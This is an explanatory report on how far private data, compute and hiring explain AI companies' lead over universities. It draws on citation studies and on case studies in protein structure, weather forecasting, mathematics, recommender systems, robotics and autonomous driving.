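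The most direct shortcut is to train on a stronger model's answers. Researchers send a company's model thousands of questions and train a smaller model to give similar answers. This is distillation again, usually in a cruder form, because the company may reveal only the text and not the probabilities behind it. A few thousand good answers can teach a small model a style of reasoning that would have taken experts months to write down. But distillation helps a university catch up much more than it helps it get ahead. The smaller model inherits the larger one's errors, and the researchers depend on a company that can raise its price, block their accounts or forbid the practice.

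In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, software decides whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. The model produces its own examples, so researchers need no teacher, only problems and a reliable checker. Xu and colleagues used this, among other methods, for Apertus 1.5.

A model can learn from its own correct answers only if it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.6 percent chance, so it will learn almost nothing from most problems. Researchers once had to get a good enough starting model from a company, but fully open models are now good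 enough for many problems.

Using answers checked by a program replaces the need for data with a need for compute, since each problem may take dozens of attempts. This favors companies over universities because of their computing resources, not their customer records. The method is much harder to use where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with advice on whether to change jobs. In such cases, records of how people reacted to the answers remain valuable.

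### Public collections of conversations

Researchers have built some public substitutes for a chatbot company's logs. WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's chatbots to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the group behind Chatbot Arena, is of similar size and includes conversations with 25 models. These collections show what people ask chatbots to do, how they phrase it and where they try again. That is enough for many studies of chatbot use and for building more realistic tests.

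Public collections of chatbot conversations contain much less information than company data about whether an answer helped. The company behind a programming assistant can see whether a programmer kept a suggested change, rewrote it or deleted it an hour later. A public chat log usually ends when the user leaves, whether satisfied or not. People who accept free access in return for publishing their chats also differ from paying customers, who may be working with confidential documents. Collections also go out of date, because questions people asked a chatbot in 2023 are a poor guide to how they use a system that can work on a task for hours.

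A company can also run experiments, such as giving two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and measuring which group comes back the next day. A researcher with a fixed collection can only study the answers that people happened to receive. The votes on Chatbot Arena come closest to such an experiment, but each records an immediate impression, not whether the answer proved useful. To do better, a university would have to run its own service. If each conversation cost 2 cents in computing, a million would cost 20,000 dollars, half of what it cost to label ImageNet, but persuading people to use the university's chatbot for their everyday work would be much harder than covering that cost.

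## How far companies lead, and how much of the lead data explain

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, while universities write most of the papers. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025 on a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one alone and five together with companies. In 2024, universities wrote 68.1 percent of the AI papers whose authors gave an affiliation, government institutions 12.4 percent and companies 11.5 percent. In the United States, companies wrote about a quarter.

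Companies' lead in models is fairly recent. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021 (introduced in a notice from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*). The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author grew more slowly, from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

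Epoch's staff choose the notable models by hand, and some of the usual criteria favour companies. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied about 650 models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* and noted that a company's model can become widely used more easily because the company already has customers. They therefore kept only models that were historically important, highly cited or better than anything before them. Academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive quarter of these models still fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s.

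A company can build a notable model from methods that others published, so citations are a better measure of its influence on other researchers than a count of its notable models.

### A few papers account for most of the citation lead

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 years of work and found that company-only teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce a state-of-the-art model.

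Färber and Tampakis compared about 72,000 AI papers by universities alone, 1,500 by companies alone and 3,800 by both together, all published since 2012. They repeated the comparison for a smaller sample of papers from five leading AI conferences and for electrical engineering, another field where companies do a lot of research.

| Sample | Measure | Company | Joint | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
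| AI journals and conferences | Mean citations | 83.6 | 70 | 17.2 |
| Five leading AI conferences | Mean citations | 80.1 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| Five leading AI conferences | Median citations | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Electrical engineering | Mean citations | 7.4 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| Electrical engineering | Median citations | 2 | 3 | 2 |

At the five AI conferences, the average company paper received more than three times as many citations as the average university paper, but the median company and university papers received the same number. A few extremely successful papers raised the companies' average. One was Google's 2018 paper on BERT, a language model that many later researchers built on. Its over 15,000 citations alone add about 10 to the average of 1,500 company papers.

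Most of these successes came from very few companies. Google wrote about one in seven of the company papers but received more than half of their citations. Without Google, the companies' average falls from 83.6 citations per paper to 41.3, and without the three leading companies it falls to 24.3, compared with 17.2 for universities. Any explanation of the companies' lead therefore has to account mainly for Google's. This rules out few explanations, because Google had enormous data sets, its own AI chips and many of the best-known researchers.

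The lead is also specific to a period and a field. Company and university papers from 2012 received nearly the same number of citations. The gap then widened, and company papers from 2015 averaged about 300 citations, compared with 21 for university papers. In electrical engineering, Färber and Tampakis found no significant difference between company and university papers. A company's wealth and famous name are therefore not enough to attract more citations. Companies must have had something in AI that they lacked in electrical engineering, but that could be data, compute or exceptional researchers.

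Publicity probably explains only a little of the gap. Färber and Tampakis also compared online attention scores, which count mentions in news reports, blogs and social media. Company papers averaged 28.6 and university papers 12, but the median was 3 for both. A paper's score was only weakly related to its number of citations.

Despite the companies' higher averages, papers by university authors alone have made up a stable majority of the 100 most cited machine-learning papers since 2010, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The leading papers that involved companies were more often written jointly with universities than by a company alone.

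These findings are compatible because universities write many more papers than companies. Suppose that one in 100 company papers becomes a major success, but only one in 1,000 university papers does. With the numbers of papers in Färber and Tampakis's sample, universities would still have 72 major successes and companies 15.

### What changed after 2012

In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors. The result surprised most experts and set off the rapid growth of deep learning. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the surprise as a natural experiment. If deep learning favoured certain organisations, they should have published more AI papers after 2012 than their record in the rest of computer science would predict.

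Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers presented at 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI. The other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had affected much less, such as mobile computing and software engineering.

The method, called synthetic control, uses the unaffected conferences to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning. Suppose that before 2012 the number of company papers at an AI conference always matched the average of two unaffected conferences. If those two had 20 and 30 company papers in 2018, the method predicts 25 for the AI conference. If it had 70, the estimated effect of deep learning is 45 papers.

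Ahmed and Wahed used a more general version, which predicts the number of papers from a group of organisations at conference *i* in year *t* as

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *η*ₜ + *βx*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ

Here *α*ᵢ is the conference's usual level, *η*ₜ is a change that affects all conferences in year *t*, and *x*ᵢₜ is the total number of papers at the conference. The last term allows for trends that affect some conferences more than others. The researchers estimated these trends, *f*ₜ, from the 47 other conferences. They used each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate *λ*ᵢ, how strongly it followed the trends. The effect of deep learning is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 on.

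| Group | Effect on papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Other companies in the Fortune Global 500 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The effect for the technology companies grew over time and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Two checks support the method. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect before 2012 when they set the date of the surprise to 2009, and they found no effect in software engineering when they treated it as the affected field.

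However, the figures count a paper once for every group with an author on it, so a joint paper by Google and Stanford appears in two rows. When the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the technology companies gained 22 papers and the top 50 universities gained 18. Most of the companies' growth came from papers written with universities, which rose by about 41 per conference, while papers by companies alone rose by only 8.

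Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split between winners and losers largely to compute. Their study gives good evidence that deep learning helped large technology companies and top universities. But deep learning raised the value of large data sets and specialist knowledge as well as compute, and the researchers list proprietary data and skilled people among the companies' advantages. Their synthetic control method measures the combined effect of all three.

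No university has a search engine's logs, yet the top 50 universities gained almost as much as the technology companies, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. Owning exclusive data can't explain that difference. Access to a partner's data could explain part of it, since papers that the top 50 wrote with companies rose by about 26 per conference. Their papers without any company author also rose by roughly 14 per conference, and that gain must have come from something else, such as better researchers or larger budgets.

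### The evidence for compute

To connect their results to compute, Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's estimates of the computing power used to train each year's best-known models. This computing power doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in compute was associated with about 29 more company papers per AI conference, but only 4 more from the top 50 universities and fewer from lower-ranked universities.

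This is weak evidence because each year's compute figure is the same for every organisation, so it does not measure how much compute Google or any university had. Anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as researchers' salaries or the size of private data sets, would produce a similar correlation.

Paper abstracts from one leading AI conference give some further support. Large technology companies and top universities mentioned graphics processors more often than universities ranked 301–500 did. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about computing requirements and about older methods that need less computing.

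Besiroglu and colleagues give more direct evidence that companies have more compute. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with company authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without them. About 30 percent of teams with company authors had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

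Money is only one reason for this gap. Running thousands of chips together requires engineers who can split a model across them and fix failures during training. Academic groups rarely employ such engineers, because a doctoral student typically works alone or in a small team. Many leading AI companies also rent out computing power or have a partner that does, so they can get it more cheaply. Academics may also choose topics that need less compute because they find those topics more interesting.

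Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words related to compute in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. When such words became 10 percent more common in a subfield, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 percent. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76 percent.

The researchers interpret these words as signs of heavy computing, but many of the words, including "scale", "size", "million", "massive" and "large-scale", could equally describe a large data set. They report that the result holds for other reasonable choices of words. Even a perfect measure of compute would not show why academics became rarer in these subfields. Academics might have been unable to afford the experiments, or companies might have moved into the subfields for commercial reasons and hired the people working there.

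Occasionally, compute rather than data limited academic teams. ProtT5-XXL, the largest model of its kind from an academically led team, was trained on public databases of protein sequences. Even with government supercomputers, the team used less than 1 percent of the compute behind the largest company model.

### Comparing a researcher's company and university papers

Yue came closest to separating the effect of working with a company from the quality of the people companies hire. The averages of 115 citations with company involvement and 38 without are based on different people's work. But 3,965 researchers in Yue's data held university and company jobs at the same time, so Yue could compare papers that the same person wrote in the same year with different teams.

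Joelle Pineau, for example, was a professor at McGill University and a research leader at Facebook. In 2018, she published a paper with colleagues from companies on why results in reinforcement learning are hard to reproduce. That year she also published work with university colleagues on adapting cancer treatment in mice and on controlling a smart wheelchair. The university papers indicate what she could do without a company.

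Yue's model predicts a paper's citations from the share of its authors' affiliations that are companies, with a separate baseline for each researcher in each year. It also adjusts for the university and for the experience of the other authors. The table shows how the companies' advantage shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. All figures count citations in the first five years. The last row also adjusts for differences between fields.

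| Comparison | Extra citations with company involvement |
|---|---|
| All papers at leading AI conferences | 202% |
| Papers by dual-affiliated researchers, no adjustment | 71% |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same year | 12–44% |

The last range is wide because a few papers have so many citations that the estimate depends on how much weight the method gives them. Yue's estimate is 12 percent with a method that reduces the influence of very large counts, 27 percent with an ordinary average, and 44 percent with a method designed for count data.

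Like Färber and Tampakis, Yue found that companies' advantage is greatest among the most successful papers. Papers with full company involvement were 54 percent more likely to be among the top 5 percent in the sample. Google had one of the larger effects, at about 30 percent, but more than 20 companies contributed to the overall advantage.

Yue calls the result a conditional correlation and does not claim it is the exact effect of working with a company. Researchers might take their most promising ideas to the company team, which would inflate the estimate. To reduce this problem, Yue looked only at papers with at least one earlier co-author, since such projects more often grow out of existing work. The estimate fell only slightly, from 12.5 to 10.8 percent. Dual-affiliated researchers may also use what they learn at the company in their university papers, which would make the measured advantage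 too small. Company and university papers also differ in topic, as Pineau's papers illustrate, and adjusting for field removes only part of that difference.

### Why counting a company's papers cannot isolate data

Yue explains the advantage by the resources that companies provide. In the theory behind the study, the quality of a paper is

*Y* = *R* × *S*

where *S* is the scientific value of the idea and *R* is the value of the resources available, set at 1 for a university. If *R* is 1.3 at a company, its papers are 30 percent better than the ideas alone would suggest. Data alone could account for that, or compute alone, or each could improve the paper by 14 percent, since 1.14 × 1.14 is about 1.3.

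Yue had no record of how much data or compute each company had, so used the number of other papers the company published that year as a proxy. The citation advantage was larger at companies that published more papers. An increase of one standard deviation, or 126 papers, was associated with roughly another 19 percent in citations.

This finding supports the idea that resources matter, but a company's output of papers reflects all of its resources. A company with excellent data and little compute would score the same on Yue's measure as one with plenty of compute and little data if each published 300 papers a year. A larger sample would not isolate the effect of data, because the companies with the most papers also tend to have the most data, compute, engineers and money.

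The number of papers a company has published may also affect citations directly. A company with 300 other papers has many employees who might cite a new one, whether or not it is better. Yue acknowledges that the study cannot determine how much each resource contributes.

### Companies hire many of the most cited researchers

Most of the difference between 115 and 38 citations disappears in Yue's comparison because companies work with researchers whose university papers are also unusually successful. Large companies hired 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count by Gofman and Jin that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Some AI researchers earned millions of dollars a year, which few universities could match. Färber and Tampakis report that a 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues found that deep learning researchers and those with more citations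 were the most likely to move to companies.

The effect of moving to a company on researchers' influence is less clear. Jurowetzki and colleagues compared researchers who moved to companies with similar researchers who did not. The movers' citations rose at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed. Yue, by contrast, found a clear advantage for company papers.

The studies measure different things. The researchers Yue studied kept their university jobs, so they could still work with students and choose many of their own projects. Researchers who move entirely to a company may gradually spend more time on products or publish less of their findings. Companies may also hire people just after their greatest success, when their citations would probably have fallen anyway. Useful data could explain a temporary boost after joining, but more compute or new colleagues could explain it equally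 well.

A small advantage in resources can produce a large difference in average citations if it attracts the best people. Suppose ten researchers would average 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 citations per paper at a university. Working at a company would raise anyone's citations by 10 percent, and the company hires the best three. Those three average 99 citations and the seven who stay average 40, so company papers receive about two and a half times as many citations even though working there adds only 10 percent.

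Data indirectly caused most of the gap if the three researchers moved to use the company's data, but had little to do with it if they moved for the salary. Yue's estimate of 12 to 44 percent covers what a company adds to a given researcher's papers, so it misses any effect that data have on who joins. Data could therefore explain more of the companies' lead than that range suggests, or almost none of it.

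### Better algorithms and the compute behind them

Developers can partly make up for limited compute with better methods. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from Ai2, does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. It credits the careful selection and cleaning of Olmo's training data. Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons in detail, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their largest models.

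Researchers need compute to discover better methods as well as to train the final model. A laboratory may run hundreds of experiments before it trains the model it releases. A university with enough compute for one big training run might still not have enough for the experiments that lead up to it.

Researchers often measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given result, so choosing better training text counts as progress. The twelvefold gain that Patel and Han found from newer text collections would count, even though all the text was public. A developer's advantage in algorithms may therefore include a good deal of knowledge about data, even if the developer has no exclusive data.

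### How a study could isolate the effect of data

The available studies mostly compare companies that have both private data and a lot of compute with universities that have neither. Separating the effects of data and compute would require studying teams that have only one of them. In a hypothetical example, equally good teams receive the following numbers of citations a year.

| | Little compute | A lot of compute |
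|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 100 | 150 |
| Private data too | 110 | 200 |

In a hypothetical example, a university without a company's data or compute receives 100 citations and the company receives 200. If the university got the data first, it would gain 10 citations from the data and then 90 from the compute. If it got the compute first, it would gain 50 from each. Data explain a tenth or half of the gap, depending on the order, and both answers are correct. When data are useful mainly to teams with enough compute, as the scaling experiments suggest, no single percentage can describe how much of the lead is due to data. A study would have to estimate citations with neither resource, with each alone, and with both.

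The cleanest way to do that would be to assign similar teams at random to the four combinations and follow their work for several years. Citations vary too much to be a practical measure of success. Given the spread in Yue's sample, a standard calculation implies that researchers comparing average citations would need about 3,400 papers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 27 percent difference. They would need a less variable measure, such as expert ratings or how well each team's new methods work on data that none of the teams had seen.

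A merger, privacy ruling or court order that changed a company's access to data but not its compute could provide a natural experiment. Researchers could compare teams that relied on the data with other teams in the same company, before and after the change. This would control for the company's wealth and reputation, but it would work only if the company did not also move chips or people between the teams.

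A more practical option would be to extend Yue's method. For each dual-affiliated researcher, one could compare papers that used private data with papers from the same company and year that used only public data, adjusting for the compute each used. This would hold the company's general resources constant. The compute would be difficult to determine, though. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this information in 519 NeurIPS papers and could work it out for only 109 models. Citations could also understate the value of private data, because other researchers cannot easily repeat or build on experiments without the data.

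## Fields with public data compared with fields with private data

Companies lead in most fields where the important data are private. But they also made the best-known recent advances in predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather with AI and proving theorems with AI, all using mostly public data. Exclusive data therefore do not seem to be the only reason companies get ahead. Private data seem to have more effect on how long a lead lasts. Universities and public institutions caught up in protein prediction and weather forecasting within about two years, but they have not caught up in autonomous driving, where the important data are private.

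### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that held about 170,000 structures in 2020. The archive's managers estimate that redoing a typical structure would cost around $100,000, so reproducing the 2020 collection would cost about $17 billion.

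DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive and on public databases of protein sequences. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other team. University groups had worked on the problem for decades and had access to the same archive.

The final training run used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. At $2 per processor-hour, 150 processors would cost about $150,000 for three weeks, which a well-funded university group could have afforded. But DeepMind could also afford many failed experiments, and it had a large full-time team that spent years on the problem, which is rarely how academic groups are organised.

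DeepMind's lead over universities was brief. In July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Academic researchers later trained OpenFold, a replica of AlphaFold 2, on public data and matched the original. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, came out in May 2024. MIT researchers reached similar accuracy with Boltz-1 about six months later.

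Non-profits also compete. In May 2026 Biohub released ESMFold2, an open model for predicting protein structures, and ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the open protein atlas made with ESMFold2. This line of models began at Meta, so Biohub's success is partly due to a company's research.

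Academic groups in this field seem to need chips more than data. Baker called a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive "transformational" for his institute, which has since developed a model with Nvidia (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*). Nvidia's engineers also wrote software to speed up training for the open model in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026).

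Private data may become more important as the field turns to drug design. Drug companies have determined many structures of proteins bound to possible drugs and kept them secret. Apheris, a software company, runs a network that trains models on several drug companies' data. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its drug-design system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins bind to small molecules. If private structures produced that gain, it would support Hartmann and Henkel's argument, but a better model or more compute could also have produced the gain.

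Researchers are trying to fill the gap in the public archive. In *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, Colbert (2026) reports that the OpenBind project released a fully open model and 717 new structures of proteins with bound molecules. The structures are enough to test a model but far too few to train one from scratch.

### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, while AI models learn from past weather what tends to happen next. Most of these AI models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that anyone can download for free. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, produces ERA5 by combining past observations with a physical model.

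Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at about a million points around the globe, predicts the state six hours later, and then repeats the step from its own prediction. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) explains that the developers pretrained the operational version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses, the centre's estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. At six-hour intervals, those 39 years contain only about 57,000 snapshots, and a richer company could not buy a longer record.

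GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather outperformed ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark, according to *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025). Some of the AI forecasts in that benchmark start from ERA5, which is not available in real time, so forecasters could not have made them on the day. Other versions start from ECMWF's operational analysis, as a working forecast would.

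Weather forecasting is a difficult case for the view that data ownership decides who leads. ECMWF made the archive of weather data, employed leading forecasters and had its own supercomputer, yet Google and Huawei used its data to beat its best-known forecast. The companies did not need enormous compute either. Google, for example, trained its GraphCast model in about four weeks on 32 of its AI chips.

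Individual and academic researchers contributed from the start. GraphCast built on a model that Ryan Keisler published alone in 2022, after training it for less than a week on a single graphics processor. Fudan University's FuXi, trained on 39 years of ERA5 data, appeared about seven months after the first Pangu-Weather paper. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) treats FuXi, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather as three leading AI models.

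Public forecasting services soon built their own models. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and then on its operational analyses (*MAUSAM*, 2025), and began using it for regular forecasts in February 2025. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute and the national weather service funded FastNet, which *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) describes.

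Because the archive is public and Google released GraphCast, outsiders can use the two together for basic research. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), researchers with public and charitable grants used GraphCast to study how much of a forecast's error comes from imperfect knowledge of the starting weather and how much from the model. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) uses GraphCast to identify a mistake in the archive itself.

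### Mathematics

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, two other central problems: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions the year before. OpenAI translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean on 19 October and published both versions on 26 October.

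User data played no obvious part in this. Most of the mathematics a model needs to learn is in published papers and textbooks. Mathematicians have also built a free library of more than 200,000 theorems in Lean. Lean can check a model's proofs automatically, so training does not have to rely on users' reactions. The company may have bought problems and solutions from experts, but universities can buy these too.

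Universities employ most of the world's research mathematicians, and university researchers produced the conjecture and most of the theory around it. OpenAI had no natural advantage in data or subject knowledge, but it had a stronger model and enough compute to search for long proofs. Of these cases, mathematics is the clearest evidence that data ownership is not the main explanation. It is too early to say how soon an academic group could produce a similar result with its own model.

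### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which songs, films or products to show each user. The best evidence of whether its choices are good is what users do next, which the company running the service records. Academic researchers have mostly relied on a few public data sets. The best known is MovieLens, a set of film ratings that a research group at the University of Minnesota collected through its own website.

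Researchers at the Russian technology company Yandex released a much larger dataset from the company's music service (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025, *Yambda-5B*). It covers a million users over about 11 months. The table compares it with earlier public datasets, using figures from the paper.

| Data set | Users | Items | Recorded interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-32M | 201,000 | 88,000 | 32 million |
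| Netflix Prize | 480,000 | 18,000 | 100 million |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 55 million | 48 million | 572 million |
| Yambda-5B | 1 million | 9.4 million | 4.8 billion |

Yambda has about 150 times as many interactions as the largest MovieLens set. It also labels whether users found a song themselves or the service recommended it. Recommendations led to 49 percent of the listens, so a researcher without this label could easily mistake the system's choices for the users' tastes. Even so, Ploshkin and colleagues write that companies routinely train on terabytes of data that academics cannot get. Two other collections of listening histories, with 2 billion and 27 billion interactions, are no longer available to researchers.

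The Yambda release also includes smaller sets with 10,000 and 100,000 users, which give some idea of how much the extra data help. Ploshkin and colleagues trained standard methods on each set and used them to predict what people would listen to the next day. They scored the top ten suggestions from 0 to 1, with more credit for correct songs near the top.

| Method | 10,000 users | 100,000 users | 1 million users |
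|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN, which finds similar songs | 0.078 | 0.071 | No result |
| SASRec, a neural network that reads a user's history in order | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| BPR, which learns to rank songs | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

Training on a hundred times as many users hardly improved BPR's score and lowered SASRec's. However, the larger sets also contain more songs, up to 9.4 million compared with 934,000 in the smallest, so picking the right ten is harder. The methods are also fairly small and old, and larger models might gain more. The best method changed from ItemKNN to SASRec when the number of users rose from 10,000 to 100,000, so a researcher with only the small set might choose the wrong method, although the difference between the two was small.

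All three methods in the table came from universities (Minnesota; the University of California, San Diego; and Hildesheim in Germany). Companies produced many of the other standard methods, and they dominate work at the largest scale. In 2024, researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters and tested it on the company's own users. Private data matter a great deal for building and testing a large commercial recommender, but universities have made fundamental contributions with much smaller public datasets.

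Companies can also experiment on live users, as chatbot companies do. Ploshkin and colleagues note that academic studies usually have to test methods on past records.

### Robotics

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that robotics researchers have no equivalent of the billions of pages that language-model developers copied from the web. Traditionally, a person makes training data by operating a robot by remote control while it records its camera images and movements. This is expensive because every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and researchers can use only some of the recordings.

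Companies have therefore turned to recording people. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers. University researchers had invented the device, but Xiaomi had the money to use it on that scale. The start-up Generalist has collected over half a million hours with wearable devices. Dyna Robotics used more than a million hours of first-person video.

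University collections are much smaller. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists about 500 hours for DROID, a well-known university-led collection of robot recordings, and about 1,100 hours for another, RH20T. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, reports that people paid by the robot maker Figure upload 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Figure takes about 14 minutes to collect as many hours as DROID contains. These hours are not equivalent, however, because Figure's videos show human hands, while DROID records the movements of a robot arm.

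More training data clearly helps robots at present. Dyna trained models on four amounts of human video and then on some robot data. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the success rate on 14 tasks rose from 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video to 28 percent with 10,000, 45 percent with 100,000 and 53 percent with a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the models trained on 100,000 hours or fewer never succeeded, but the one trained on a million succeeded 90 percent of the time.

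*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar tasks. One robot's success rate was 17.1 percent after its model trained on 300 hours of data, 27.3 percent after 5,000 and 44.1 percent after 30,000. The researchers did not hold compute constant, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training. Xiaomi's experiments separate the effect of data from that of model size a little better. Its 5-billion-parameter model began to overfit, or learn its training examples too closely, when it had only 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data. Doubling the model's size helped less than adding data.

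These data are scarce and valuable, and most companies paid for them rather than getting them by serving customers. Figure has committed a billion dollars to collecting them and has already paid out 15 million. Companies can also buy recordings from specialist suppliers. 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), a promotional article, says that the supplier Maxinsights holds 1.5 million hours and counts Google DeepMind, Figure and Dyna among its customers. As with Reddit's posts, no single buyer has exclusive access to such data.

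The gap between companies and universities in robotics is therefore largely financial. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, 2026). The founders of the warehouse-robot company Dexory told Lichtenberg that a lack of data still holds the field back.

Qwen's robot model is evidence that developers can get strong results with open data. The team used about 11,400 hours from open robot collections and 1,900 hours of open videos of people's hands. Software replaced the hands with 15 kinds of robot arm, which turned the 1,900 hours into 24,800 hours of synthetic robot data. The model beat π0.5, a leading model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, on every test the team ran under unfamiliar conditions.

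But Qwen is part of a large company, so its result shows that a company can do without private robot data, but is only weak evidence about whether a university could do as well. Some academic researchers work at this scale by collaborating with companies. Researchers from Peking University, Tsinghua University, Nvidia, the robot maker Galbot and other institutions trained the model in *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) on more than 30,000 hours of data.

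### Driving

Universities led early research on self-driving cars. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the US government's driving contests in 2005 and 2007, and Google hired leading members of both teams for the project that became Waymo. In 2012, an academic group released the KITTI dataset, which *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes as the first standardised set of real-world driving benchmarks. Later public datasets often came from companies' robotaxi fleets.

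Public driving data have grown but remain small. *ReDrive* (2026) describes three sets that researchers use:

| Public data set | Amount of driving |
|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds, or 5.6 hours |
| nuPlan | About 1,200 hours, of which 120 include all the sensor recordings |
| Nvidia's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles | About 1,700 hours from 25 countries |

Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026). At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, almost 6,000 times as many as in the Nvidia set.

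The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a hazard, such as a mattress falling off a truck, occurs once in every 10,000 hours of driving. A researcher with 1,700 hours of data has about a 16 percent chance of having even one example, while Waymo should have encountered the hazard about 1,000 times. A simulator can produce more examples, but only of hazards its designers have thought of.

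Poor public data can also mislead researchers about which methods work. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces an open set of difficult driving situations from Waymo, discusses earlier tests of driving systems on nuScenes, a public dataset. Some researchers found that a program could score well by continuing the car's recent motion without using any camera images, so a good score did not mean that a system could drive.

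However, having the most data has not been enough to lead a field. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras, so it can record much more driving than Waymo's smaller fleet. Yet Kothari describes Waymo as the US leader in paid driverless rides in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla's robotaxis reached that total in December 2026, and it was unclear whether it included trips with a human supervisor.

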